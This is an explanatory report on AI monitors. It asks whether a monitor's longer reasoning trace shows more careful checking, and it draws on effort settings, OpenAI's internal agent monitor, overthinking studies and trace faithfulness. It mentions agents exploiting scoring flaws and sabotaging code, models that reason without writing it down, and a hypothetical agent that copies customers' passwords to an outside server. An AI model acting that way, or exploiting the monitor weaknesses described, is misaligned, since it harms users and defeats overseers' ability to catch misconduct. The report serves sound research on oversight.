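# Does longer reasoning by an AI monitor indicate more careful scrutiny?

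## AI monitors, reasoning length and the claim to be tested

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads what another AI system has done and decides whether to flag it. Demand for monitors has grown with AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents run commands, edit files and send messages faster than a human reviewer can follow. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, where one frontier AI agent reviews the actions of another, along with the text in which that agent planned them. When the monitor flags something, a person may investigate, or software may stop the agent before it does harm.

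A monitor is a kind of judge, which is any AI model that scores, compares or ranks outputs, or marks them right or wrong. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the set of samples to evaluate, C is the context (instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples) and R is the outcome. With one sample the outcome is an absolute score or label, with two it is a preference, and with more it is a ranking. For a monitor, X is a record of another system's conduct, and the task is to decide whether something went wrong. A guard model is a judge that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one that takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict on how the policy applies. A video game forum, for example, could give it a rule about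 posts that discuss cheating.

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, and its length is usually counted in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives the usual range as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, or from a long paragraph to a short book. OpenAI does not show developers the raw trace of these models, only a count of the tokens they are charged for and a summary if they ask for one. Anyone who runs gpt-oss-safeguard can read its raw trace.

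Monitoring involves two reasoning traces. The agent writes one while it works, and the monitor may read it as evidence. The monitor writes the other while it weighs that evidence. Much of the research is about the agent's trace. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, reported that GPT-4o could read the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, and detect it exploiting flaws in the scoring of its coding tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later reported that agents that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. That finding is about how much the agent's trace reveals, whereas the question here is whether a monitor that reasons for longer before its verdict has checked the case more carefully.

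### How to describe a monitor's quality

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 sessions, and in 100 of them an agent does something it should not. A monitor gives every session a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 70 or more. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
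| Harmless sessions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Readers need both figures because accuracy alone misleads when misconduct is rare. A monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 99% of these sessions, while the monitor in the table is correct on 97.8% but is obviously more useful. Because harmless sessions are so numerous, even a 2% false-positive rate means that about seven in ten flags are wrong.

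The threshold of 70 is the monitor's operating point. If the company raises it to 90, the same monitor with the same scores might catch 50 of the bad sessions and wrongly flag 20 harmless ones. Recall falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0.2%, but the monitor is just as good at telling good sessions from bad. Similarly, if a monitor flags more of everything when it reasons for longer, its recall rises without it getting any better at telling sessions apart. A fair comparison fixes the false-positive rate, often at a very low level, and compares the monitors' recall at that rate.

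Even good figures for a monitor apply only to the cases tested, and an agent that wants to avoid detection will not produce the same mix of cases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on monitoring agents through their reasoning, warns that a monitor's accuracy is not enough to determine whether it will prevent harm, and suggests that evaluations may need people who try to defeat the monitor.

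### What an effort setting does

An effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, makes a model reason for shorter or longer. The developer trains the model to adjust its reasoning length in response to a label, which the operator supplies. For OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, the operator inserts a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" into the instructions that precede the conversation, and a higher level raises the average length of the trace (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). *K2-V2* (2025) describes similar training by another developer. The K2-V2 team used gpt-oss-120b to help produce training examples at three levels of effort, and put a different marker at the start of the reasoning for each level. The trained model wrote traces of fairly consistent length at low and medium effort. Lengths varied widely at high effort, which the team reads as a sign that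 the model can fit its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem.

Anthropic's *Effort*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, calls the effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still reasons about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Levels such as "high" are also relative to each model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, do different amounts of thinking at the same named level, and Anthropic tells developers to run new tests instead of carrying a setting over.

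It is uncertain how much the effort setting changes the length of the reasoning trace. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran both gpt-oss models at three effort levels on six reasoning tasks. On arithmetic, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low effort. On logic problems with longer traces, the setting made more difference, but still little compared with the differences between tasks. They conclude that the setting caps trace length, and that training has already fixed how much the model writes for each type of problem.

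*BiasTrace* (2026) fits that account less well. In its tests of biased answers, gpt-oss-120b averaged 86 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The median at low effort was zero, so the model wrote no reasoning for at least half the questions. A cap that only cut off long traces would presumably not have shortened an 86-token trace. The effect of the effort setting seems to depend on the task, and an operator who sets a monitor to high effort cannot assume that it will write more about any particular session.

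The effort setting can also change more than the text a monitor writes. Some monitors receive a whole transcript at once, while others have tools to open files or search logs. According to Anthropic's documentation, models with tools make fewer and terser tool calls at lower effort, and Claude Haiku 5.5 on its low setting is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts. This is probably the best reason to expect effort and care to go together, since a monitor that makes more tool calls may see more of the evidence. However, this is vendor guidance and comes without figures. Anthropic also lists symptoms of too much effort in a lesson for users, including cases where the model reaches a correct answer, keeps verifying it and then rejects it. Researchers call this overthinking, meaning reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, or that makes the answer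 worse.

### Effort as assurance: OpenAI's internal monitor

Developers already cite reasoning effort when they describe their safeguards. In March 2026 OpenAI said that the monitor for its internal coding agents runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that the monitor receives the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. It assigns a category and severity level within 30 minutes of a session ending, and people review suspicious cases. Over five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's run), and less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

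The phrase "maximum reasoning effort" gives some information about the monitor's quality, because there is evidence that this setting affects how well monitors perform. OpenAI published tests in December 2025 that varied the reasoning effort of several monitors, all watching GPT-5 Thinking. Monitors that reason did better at higher effort. In a companion test on o4-mini, extra effort helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought, as the internal monitor can. So it is reasonable to expect GPT-5.4 Thinking to be a better monitor at maximum effort than at low effort.

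We can't infer the monitor's recall or false-positive rate from its effort level, so how good it is remains open. A thousand alerts in at least ten million trajectories is at most about one in 10,000, if a conversation and a trajectory are roughly the same unit. Since nearly all sessions are presumably harmless, the false-positive rate at that severity must be very low. We can't infer recall from the alert count, because a monitor could have raised a thousand alerts whether it missed nine tenths of the misconduct or none of it.

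OpenAI offered two pieces of evidence on missed cases. First, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but people had already noticed those cases, which were probably the more conspicuous ones. Second, the monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI cautioned that this test is easier for the monitor than real deployments in several respects. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure the false-negative rate, the share of bad cases missed, on open-ended real traffic. A reader who assumes from "maximum effort" that the monitor misses little is therefore guessing.

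The setting also doesn't show how much the monitor wrote about a typical session, or whether the top level did better than the one below it. In its guide, OpenAI lists security and code review among the common uses of its "xhigh" level, but advises developers to choose that level only when their tests show a clear benefit, and to treat effort as a setting to tune rather than the main way to recover quality. Anthropic gives similar advice about Claude Fable 5.2, saying that most of the gain is reached by the "high" level and that gains above it are uneven.

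OpenAI had already reported an input of this kind in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard. It described an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that reasons about whether content breaks a policy, and said that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That is a large share, but it measures only how much compute was used. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from a policy. Those classifiers run quickly, use little compute and write no reasoning.

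By October 2026, OpenAI was describing a layered system in which probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) sit beneath a reviewing model and an investigating agent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists evaluation methods that include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people play the attacker. Methods like these can be used to estimate recall, but an effort level cannot.

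### From length to care in four premises

Anyone who takes a long trace as a sign of a careful check relies on four premises, usually without spelling them out:

1. More tokens mean more computation on this case.
2. That computation goes into reaching the verdict.
3. The monitor directs it at the relevant evidence.
4. More examination of that kind gives better verdicts.

The link between tokens and computation is the most reliable of these, as long as the comparison stays within one model. The model performs a round of calculation for every token it writes, whether the token advances an argument or repeats the question. The link is weaker between models. Larger models use more computation per token, as OpenAI points out, so a few lines from a large model can take more computation than a page from a small one. The extra computation also gives larger models more room to reason internally without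 writing that reasoning out.

In recent models, the length of written reasoning may be even less closely linked to the amount of computation. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down when their underlying text prediction improves, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers saw less of the reasoning behind OpenAI's Astra model's answers in visible text. Both discuss models that are being monitored, but developers build monitors from the same models, so a monitor could also do a great deal of computation and write very little.

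It is disputed whether the written reasoning produces the verdict. A model could settle on an answer early and fill the rest of the trace with justification, in which case the computation would be real but the verdict would not depend on it. Hu and Wang have some evidence against the more cynical view that the trace is pure filler. They compared easier and harder variants of arithmetic problems, such as sums of two numbers and sums of three, and the gpt-oss models wrote more for the harder variant in 47 of 48 comparisons. Pure filler would be unlikely to track difficulty so closely. But Hu and Wang say their results do not settle whether a trace faithfully represents the underlying computation, and a trace can grow with difficulty without determining the answer.

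An example makes the remaining premises easier to see. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug in a payments program and changes twelve files. Eleven of the changes are harmless, but in the twelfth file, a deployment script, the agent has added a line that copies customers' passwords to an outside address. Three monitors review the session.

One monitor pads its reasoning to 3,000 tokens by restating the task twice, listing the file names and promising to be thorough. It then passes the session because the agent reported success in its closing message. The computation is real, but if someone deleted the bad line from the session, the monitor would write much the same text and give the same verdict.

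Another monitor reads all twelve files and writes a single sentence of about fifteen tokens, saying that the deployment script sends passwords to an outside server and should be flagged. Reading the files also took computation, which a count of reasoning tokens leaves out. The monitor would pass the session if the line that sends the passwords were deleted, so its verdict depends on the evidence, and a longer trace would have added nothing.

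The last monitor opens the file with the payment logic and reasons about it for pages. It follows each variable, suspects two faults and correctly rules out both. It then passes the session without opening the other eleven files. The reasoning isn't padding, since it is sound and leads to the verdict, but the monitor's coverage, the share of the relevant material that it examined, is one file in twelve. If the agent had behaved well, the same partial reading would have produced a correct verdict, so a single correct verdict doesn't prove that the check was careful either.

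These cases distinguish five things that people tend to conflate when they use the word "thorough". Length is the number of tokens in the trace. Computation is all the calculation the model does, including while it reads. Effort, in this report, is the level the operator asked for, and all three monitors could have been running at the maximum. Scrutiny means examining the evidence relevant to a verdict, so that the verdict depends on what it shows. Accuracy is how often the verdicts are right over many cases, which for a monitor means recall and the false-positive rate together.

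### Longer than what?

Experiments on reasoning length can seem to contradict each other because "longer" may refer to three different comparisons.

If a monitor writes 400 tokens about one session and 9,000 about the next at the same setting, the most likely explanation is that the second session was harder to assess. Hu and Wang found that gpt-oss traces were longer on problems that took people more time, in every task and at every effort level, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. Models also get hard problems wrong more often. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, reports that the gpt-oss models used more tokens on questions they eventually answered incorrectly, though this does not show that the extra tokens caused the errors.

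A comparison of repeated attempts at one case removes differences in difficulty. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same monitor can review the same session ten times at the same setting and write ten traces of different lengths. A long attempt may have turned up a lead that the short ones missed. It may also have made a mistake early on and spent pages recovering from it. Nobody chose the length, so a gap in accuracy between long and short attempts still does not show what additional reasoning would do. (Hu and Wang switched the randomness off, so their experiment has no bearing on this comparison.)

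The third possibility is to run the same cases at a lower effort setting and then at a higher one. Only this comparison intervenes on effort, because the experimenter changes the setting, holds the cases and the model fixed, and compares the verdicts. *Medmarks* also includes this comparison. Although the gpt-oss models wrote more on the questions they failed, they did better overall at high effort than at medium. These findings are compatible because models write longer traces on difficult questions and fail them more often, but may still do better across the whole set when they reason more.

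*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems that require inferring an explanation, once at low effort and once at high. On the third that people found hardest, the model solved 36 of 52 problems (69.2%) at high effort and 28 (53.8%) at low. High effort brought no such advantage on the easiest third. The difference is eight problems, for one small model, on a task that is not monitoring. If monitors behave the same way, higher effort would help with the few ambiguous sessions and do little for the routine ones.

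OpenAI's tests of monitors at different effort levels were interventions of this sort, so they lend some support to a policy of running a monitor at maximum effort. They lend much less support to trusting a particular verdict because its trace is very long. A reviewer who does that is comparing different cases at one effort setting, where a longer trace may mainly reflect a harder case. Even a clean intervention on effort does not change length alone. A higher setting can also lead a monitor with tools to open more files, and if it then catches more misconduct, the reason may be the extra files rather than the longer reasoning.

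## What makes a reasoning trace long, and when length goes with error

Within one model, a longer trace means more computation. Trace length sometimes reflects how much computation a case needs, but it also depends on how uncertain the model is, how closely the case resembles its training data, which model it is, and how its developer trained it. A reviewer who reads length as care assumes that a session with a 9,000-token trace needed more computation than one with a 400-token trace. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, science questions and puzzles, where researchers know the right answers, and little comes from monitoring.

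### Difficult cases and unfamiliar ones

Harder problems usually draw longer traces. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four models 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's average output grew from about 4,200 tokens to 19,900, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. Kimi K2's average output grew from 10,600 tokens to 61,300, and its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 1.0%. The longest outputs were nearly always wrong, but the models wrote them about the hardest puzzles, so this doesn't show that writing more lowered accuracy.

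Trace length can also stop rising with difficulty on the hardest problems. Qwen 3 235B wrote hardly more at the hardest level than at the one below it (23,600 tokens against 23,100) and solved none of the hardest puzzles. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes experiments where traces grew with puzzle complexity up to a point and then shrank, even though the models had tokens to spare. If monitors behave the same way, a short trace could mean that the session was routine or that it was far too hard for the monitor.

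Puzzle levels are a fairly rough measure of difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, got an exact one using A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a maze. A\* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of distance covered so far and estimated distance left, then examines its neighbours. The number of these operations measures the maze's difficulty, at least for A\*. The team ran the algorithm on 500,000 mazes, each a 30-by-30 grid, and wrote out every operation as text. They then trained a language model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on these records, so that it would write out its own search before giving a path.

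If the model had learned to fit its reasoning to the problem, its trace for a new maze would be about as long as the A\* record for that maze. This was roughly true for new mazes of the type it had trained on, where it found a valid path 80% of the time. On other types of maze the match was much looser, and on one type it disappeared. On the easiest problems, 100 grids with no walls, the model produced a valid path for only five, and on some it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

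Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem lies from the training data rather than how hard it is. That seems too strong as a general claim, because length did follow difficulty on familiar mazes. The model was also small and had learned by imitation from a single type of maze. It failed on 95 of 100 empty grids, so it may have been malfunctioning. Commercial models train on far more varied material. In Hu and Wang's tests, the length of gpt-oss traces followed difficulty.

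The two results are compatible if reasoning length increases with difficulty on familiar kinds of problem but is an unreliable sign of difficulty on unfamiliar ones. A monitor will encounter both kinds. It might produce a very long trace for a session in a rare programming language, or one with an unusual log format, even if nothing in the session is hard to judge.

### Uncertainty and wrong answers

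Models also tend to write more when they get a question wrong. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared the trace lengths of right and wrong answers from three open-weight models on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, science and mathematics. On every benchmark, the median trace for wrong answers was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median for right answers. These ratios pool the three models, whose usual trace lengths differ, so they may partly reflect which model made the errors.

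But the pattern also appears within each model. Braun and colleagues measure its strength with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is chance. Length alone reached 70.1% for Gemma 4, 67.7% for Qwen3.5 and 67.8% for Magistral 1.1. The average of 68.6% was slightly higher than that of semantic entropy, a purpose-built measure of uncertainty that needs ten sampled answers to every question. Length is therefore a useful warning sign over many cases but weak evidence about any one of them, since the right answer has the longer trace in about three pairs out of ten.

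Uncertainty is a plausible reason for the extra length, but two traces of equal length can involve quite different amounts of it. The U-Space method detects signs of uncertainty in a model's internal activity. When the team compared only traces of similar length, the method's AUROC fell by just 1.8 points, to about 69%, so it was detecting something that a token count misses.

The same team also lengthened traces artificially. They asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 simple factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled the space for reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting (1, 2, 3 and so on). The model's preferred answer stayed the same at every length. As the counting went on, uncertainty scores that add up a quantity over all the tokens rose and scores that take an average fell, even though the counting had nothing to do with the questions.

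How well length predicts errors depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected 74,944 answers from eight open-weight models on five benchmarks, counting a model run with and without reasoning as two. On MATH-500, which has math problems with free-form answers, the AUROC for predicting errors from length ranged from 84% to 93%. It was 8 to 22 points lower on the other benchmarks for all eight models. Althoubi calls length the least portable signal in the study.

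Length can still predict errors on a new benchmark. Its highest AUROC, 96.5%, came from one of those other four, which also consists of competition mathematics with free-form answers. The weak results were on multiple-choice questions, where the AUROC ranged from 52% to 80%. A monitor that must either flag or pass a session has a task more like multiple choice, so the length of its trace is probably a poor guide to whether its verdict is wrong.

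Althoubi counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", which could be signs that the model had doubts or reconsidered. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count predicted errors with an AUROC of 80.7%, but after a correction for trace length this fell to 47.4%, slightly worse than chance. Long traces contain more of these hedging words mainly because they are longer.

### Longer attempts at the same question

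Much of the evidence so far compares answers to different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain it. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, controlled for difficulty by having four reasoning models answer every question 20 times. They compared the shortest attempt, the longest attempt and a random attempt at each of 90 math competition problems and 198 hard science questions.

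| Model | Shortest attempt right | Random attempt right | Longest attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

These are averages over the mathematics competitions. The longest attempt does much worse than a random one for every model. The shortest attempt does better than a random one, but by a smaller and less consistent margin. In one competition, QwQ-32B's shortest attempts were right 66.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for randomly chosen attempts. It is therefore safer to conclude that an unusually long attempt is a bad sign than that the shortest is always best.

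Hassid and colleagues also report that harder questions still need longer reasoning. The two findings are compatible because a hard question takes more steps, so all 20 attempts at it tend to be long. Among those 20, an attempt that takes a wrong turn gets longer whether it backtracks or continues in the wrong direction. Consistent with this, the shorter attempts contained fewer reversals.

The team turned this into a method that runs several attempts in parallel, stops them all as soon as three have finished, and takes a majority vote among those three. It consistently beat a majority vote among all the attempts and took up to a third less time. But the method chooses among attempts, so its success does not show that cutting a particular attempt short would improve it.

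People seem to show the opposite pattern, at least on one task. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data on people and models that had worked on the same problems. The clearest results are for H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to draw longer traces from the models, although the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). On any one puzzle, however, people who solved it had generally spent longer on it than people who failed, while models that failed had written more than those that succeeded. The ratio of length in failed attempts to length in successful ones was about 1.9 times as high for models as for people.

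One explanation is that some people gave up early where models kept writing. On-screen records of people's actions partly support this. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter made a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter made 79. So some people stopped early, but others worked hard and still failed.

The contrast is also less clear outside H-ARC. It was weaker on a set of intuitive reasoning problems. On a third task, about relations between things, when Wang analysed people and models separately, longer attempts succeeded more often in both groups, though each model made only five to eight errors. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the figures compare different models, whereas Hassid and colleagues compared repeated attempts by the same model.

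Even with those limits, the H-ARC result is a reason to be careful about applying intuitions about human effort to models. It may be reasonable to trust a colleague's conclusion more when they spend an unusually long time on a case, but when the reviewer is a model, unusually long reasoning could easily be a reason to trust the conclusion less.

### Model habits and training

Some models write more than others even when their accuracy is nearly the same. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,600 tokens per question with 84.5% accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7,500 with 83.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting wrote 26 times as much as GPT-5.4 at medium, with almost equal accuracy.

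These gaps are larger than a typical user would see, because the team picked the questions on which token counts varied most between models. They still show that a raw token count means little unless you know which model produced it. If a company moved its monitor from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the traces might shrink by three quarters while the verdicts stayed about as good.

Across models, longer output can be a sign of a weaker model. Du and colleagues found that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's output was on average 4.4 times as long as the 397-billion-parameter model's, but its accuracy was 21.5%, compared with 67.5% for the larger model. Within a single model, though, a higher effort setting could improve accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 86.0% at medium effort and 90.0% at its "xhigh" setting, which used 2.8 times as many tokens.

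Training explains part of these habits. Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Palod and colleagues point out that this usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly train the model to fit the length of its trace to the problem.

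One popular method also had a flaw that could push length in a particular direction. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score relative to the group's average. If half the answers are right, each right answer scores +1 and each wrong answer scores −1. The original version then divides that score by the number of tokens in the answer and applies the result to every token:

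- A wrong answer of 100 tokens receives −1/100, or −0.01 per token.
- A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives −1/1,000, or −0.001 per token.

Training therefore discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly. It also reinforces each token of a short right answer more strongly than each token of a long one. Over many rounds, this favours short right answers and long wrong ones, which is the same pattern found in tests of finished models.

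Zichen Liu and colleagues described this bias in 2025 in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), drops the division by each answer's length, and in their experiments it curbed the growth in the length of wrong answers. DAPO, another method from 2025, averages over the tokens of all the answers, so each token counts equally regardless of its answer's length. I don't know how much the original formula affects current models, because leading developers rarely publish such details of their training.

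The formula is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On MATH-500, Althoubi found the strongest link between length and error in Gemma-3-27B, which, according to the study, had no training for reasoning. Variation in problem difficulty is enough to produce such a link.

Developers can also deliberately change how long a model's traces tend to be. Hassid and colleagues sampled several traces for each training question, then trained two Qwen models on different selections of them. Models trained on the shortest traces wrote less and performed better, while those trained on the longest wrote more with no significant gain in accuracy.

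### Measuring overthinking by cutting traces short

Researchers measure overthinking, or reasoning past the point where it helps, by cutting off a finished trace at several points and having the model answer from each shortened version. This shows roughly when the model could first have answered correctly and whether the reasoning after that point helped.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six open-weight models. They sampled 16 traces for each question, cut each trace about every 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at every cut. Let L(k) be the number of tokens kept at cut k, P(k) the share of answers from that cut that are right, and n the end of the full trace. The peak, k\*, is the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. They then define two measures:

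- Overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k\*)/L(n), the share of tokens that come after the peak.
- Accuracy degradation = P(k\*) − P(n), the accuracy lost between the peak and the end.

Suppose a trace has 8,000 tokens. Cutting it after 3,000 gives 14 right answers out of 16, the most at any cut, while the full trace gives 12. The overthinking ratio is then 62.5%, and the accuracy degradation is 12.5 percentage points.

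On average, 64.3% of reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked (the overthinking ratio), and accuracy at the end of the full trace was 9.03 points below the peak. Of the six models, gpt-oss-20b had the lowest ratio, at 41.1%. A higher ratio did not mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH-500, 78.8% of tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, while on hard science questions 61.4% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 17.0 points. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged. Two traces from the same model on the same question differed in their overthinking ratio by 20 points on average.

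The 9-point drop is probably an overestimate, because the method treats the cut with the highest measured accuracy as the peak. Suppose a model's true accuracy were 50% at every cut, so that extra reasoning neither helped nor harmed. With only 16 answers per cut, chance would push some measured accuracies above 50% and others below. The highest of 20 cuts would average about 73%, and the method would report a loss of about 23 points where there was none. This chance variation is largest when the model is unsure of its answers, which may partly explain why the hard science questions show the largest drop. The estimate of wasted tokens is also uncertain when accuracy is nearly flat, since the highest-scoring cut can then fall anywhere in the trace by chance.

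Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, use a simpler test to separate wasted reasoning from harmful reasoning. They find the earliest point at which the model gives the right answer if its reasoning is cut off there. They call the reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the final answer is also right, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong, because the model would have been right had it stopped earlier.

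The main tests used models that work with both images and text. Harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers. Stopping every trace as soon as it reached the correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average, but this requires knowing the answers in advance. Simple early-stopping rules removed up to half of the wasted reasoning but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

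This measure can also be skewed by luck, because an early guess that happens to be right counts as a solution. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, yet they found more harmful overthinking on free-form ones. That is a fair defence of their results, but it would not apply to a monitor with only two possible verdicts. A monitor that switched between "flag" and "pass" would almost always give the right verdict at some point, so the test would count any final error as a correct judgment that further reasoning had overturned.

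The survey by Hu and colleagues describes some conditions that trigger overthinking. One is a question with missing information, where models often notice the gap early and then keep raising doubts and guessing what the user meant. Another is a conflict between a model's first intuitive answer and its later reasoning. Monitors could face both. If part of an agent's log is missing, for example, a monitor might write pages about what the missing part could have contained, and the length of its trace would reflect the gap more than anything it had checked.

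### Length and the organisation of reasoning

A long trace might still be better reasoning, even if its final answer is no more reliable. To test something close to this, Berdoz and colleagues turned traces for solved logic puzzles into graphs. Each point in a graph is a claim, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and each arrow connects a claim to one that follows from it. They then calculated a reasoning-flow efficiency, η, for each graph:

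η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C\*|)

Here |V| is the number of claims in the trace, and |C\*| is the smallest number of claims needed to state the full solution. H is an entropy that measures how widely the flow of reasoning spreads over the claims. Suppose a trace contains 400 claims, the solution needs 25, and the flow is as spread out as if it ran evenly through 100 claims. Then η is log(400/100) divided by log(400/25), or 0.5. A trace that concentrated its flow on 25 claims would score 1, and one that spread it evenly over all 400 would score 0.

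Efficiency had essentially no relationship with token count (r = −0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). A second calculation in the same paper gives −0.12, still very weak. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from a trace's length about whether its reasoning was focused or scattered.

The extra tokens in longer traces went mainly to checking and side reasoning around the solution (r = 0.53). That is mostly waste on a puzzle the model has already solved, but operators want a monitor to check, so a low efficiency score would not by itself show that a monitor is careless. The measurement is also limited, because the main analysis covers only solved puzzles and the team used language models to extract the claims and the links between them. When people inspected 200 of those links, they found 75.5% fully correct.

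### How pooled figures mislead

If long traces go with hard cases and hard cases go with errors, long traces will go with errors even when the extra reasoning helps. Suppose a monitor reviews 100 easy sessions and 100 hard ones, and someone sorts its reviews into short and long:

| | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard cases | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 48 of 80 right (60%) |
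| All cases | 82 of 100 right (82%) | 67 of 100 right (67%) |

Long reviews were more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard cases. Their overall accuracy, shown in the bottom row, is 15 points lower only because most of them dealt with hard cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If short and long reviews had each covered equal numbers of easy and hard cases, and each group's accuracy on each kind had stayed the same, the short ones would have been right 70% of the time and the long ones 77.5%.

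The opposite error is also possible. If the words "short" and "long" in the table were swapped, the monitor would write at length about easy cases and briefly about hard ones. This is plausible, since Hu and colleagues report that models often write far too much about simple problems and too little about complex ones. Long reviews would then be right 82% of the time and short ones 67%, and an operator could conclude that long reasoning makes the monitor more accurate, even though the longer reviews would be less accurate on both kinds of case.

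So a raw correlation between length and accuracy, positive or negative, doesn't settle whether more reasoning helps. Splitting the cases into easy and hard helps only as far as the labels capture real differences in difficulty. Within the "hard" group, the monitor may still have written its longest reviews about the hardest sessions, in which case even the 10-point advantage in the table would understate how much the extra reasoning helped. Comparing repeated attempts at the same question avoids this problem, so the results from Hassid and colleagues are stronger evidence than any pooled comparison. Still, only an experiment that deliberately varies the monitor's reasoning effort on the same cases can show how additional reasoning affects its verdicts.

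## Reasoning written after the verdict is settled

The second premise is that the monitor uses the computation to reach its verdict. This would be false if the verdict were already fixed as "pass" before the monitor wrote anything, however long the trace.

Researchers usually discuss this problem in terms of faithfulness. A faithful reasoning trace includes the considerations that produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful in two ways. If the model had already settled on its answer, the written reasoning had no effect on it. If the trace omits something that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the question, the reasoning may still have affected the answer, but a reader can't tell from the trace what else did.

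### Finding out when a model has settled

One method predicts a model's answer from its internal activity. As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, had reasoning models answer thousands of multiple-choice questions and saved the activations at every token. They trained a probe to predict the model's final answer, A to D, using only the activations from the first part of a trace, cut at a random point. On new questions, the probe gave a probability for each option at every point in the trace. If it gives 95% to option B after one sentence, and the model goes on to answer B, information about the answer was present in the activations almost from the start.

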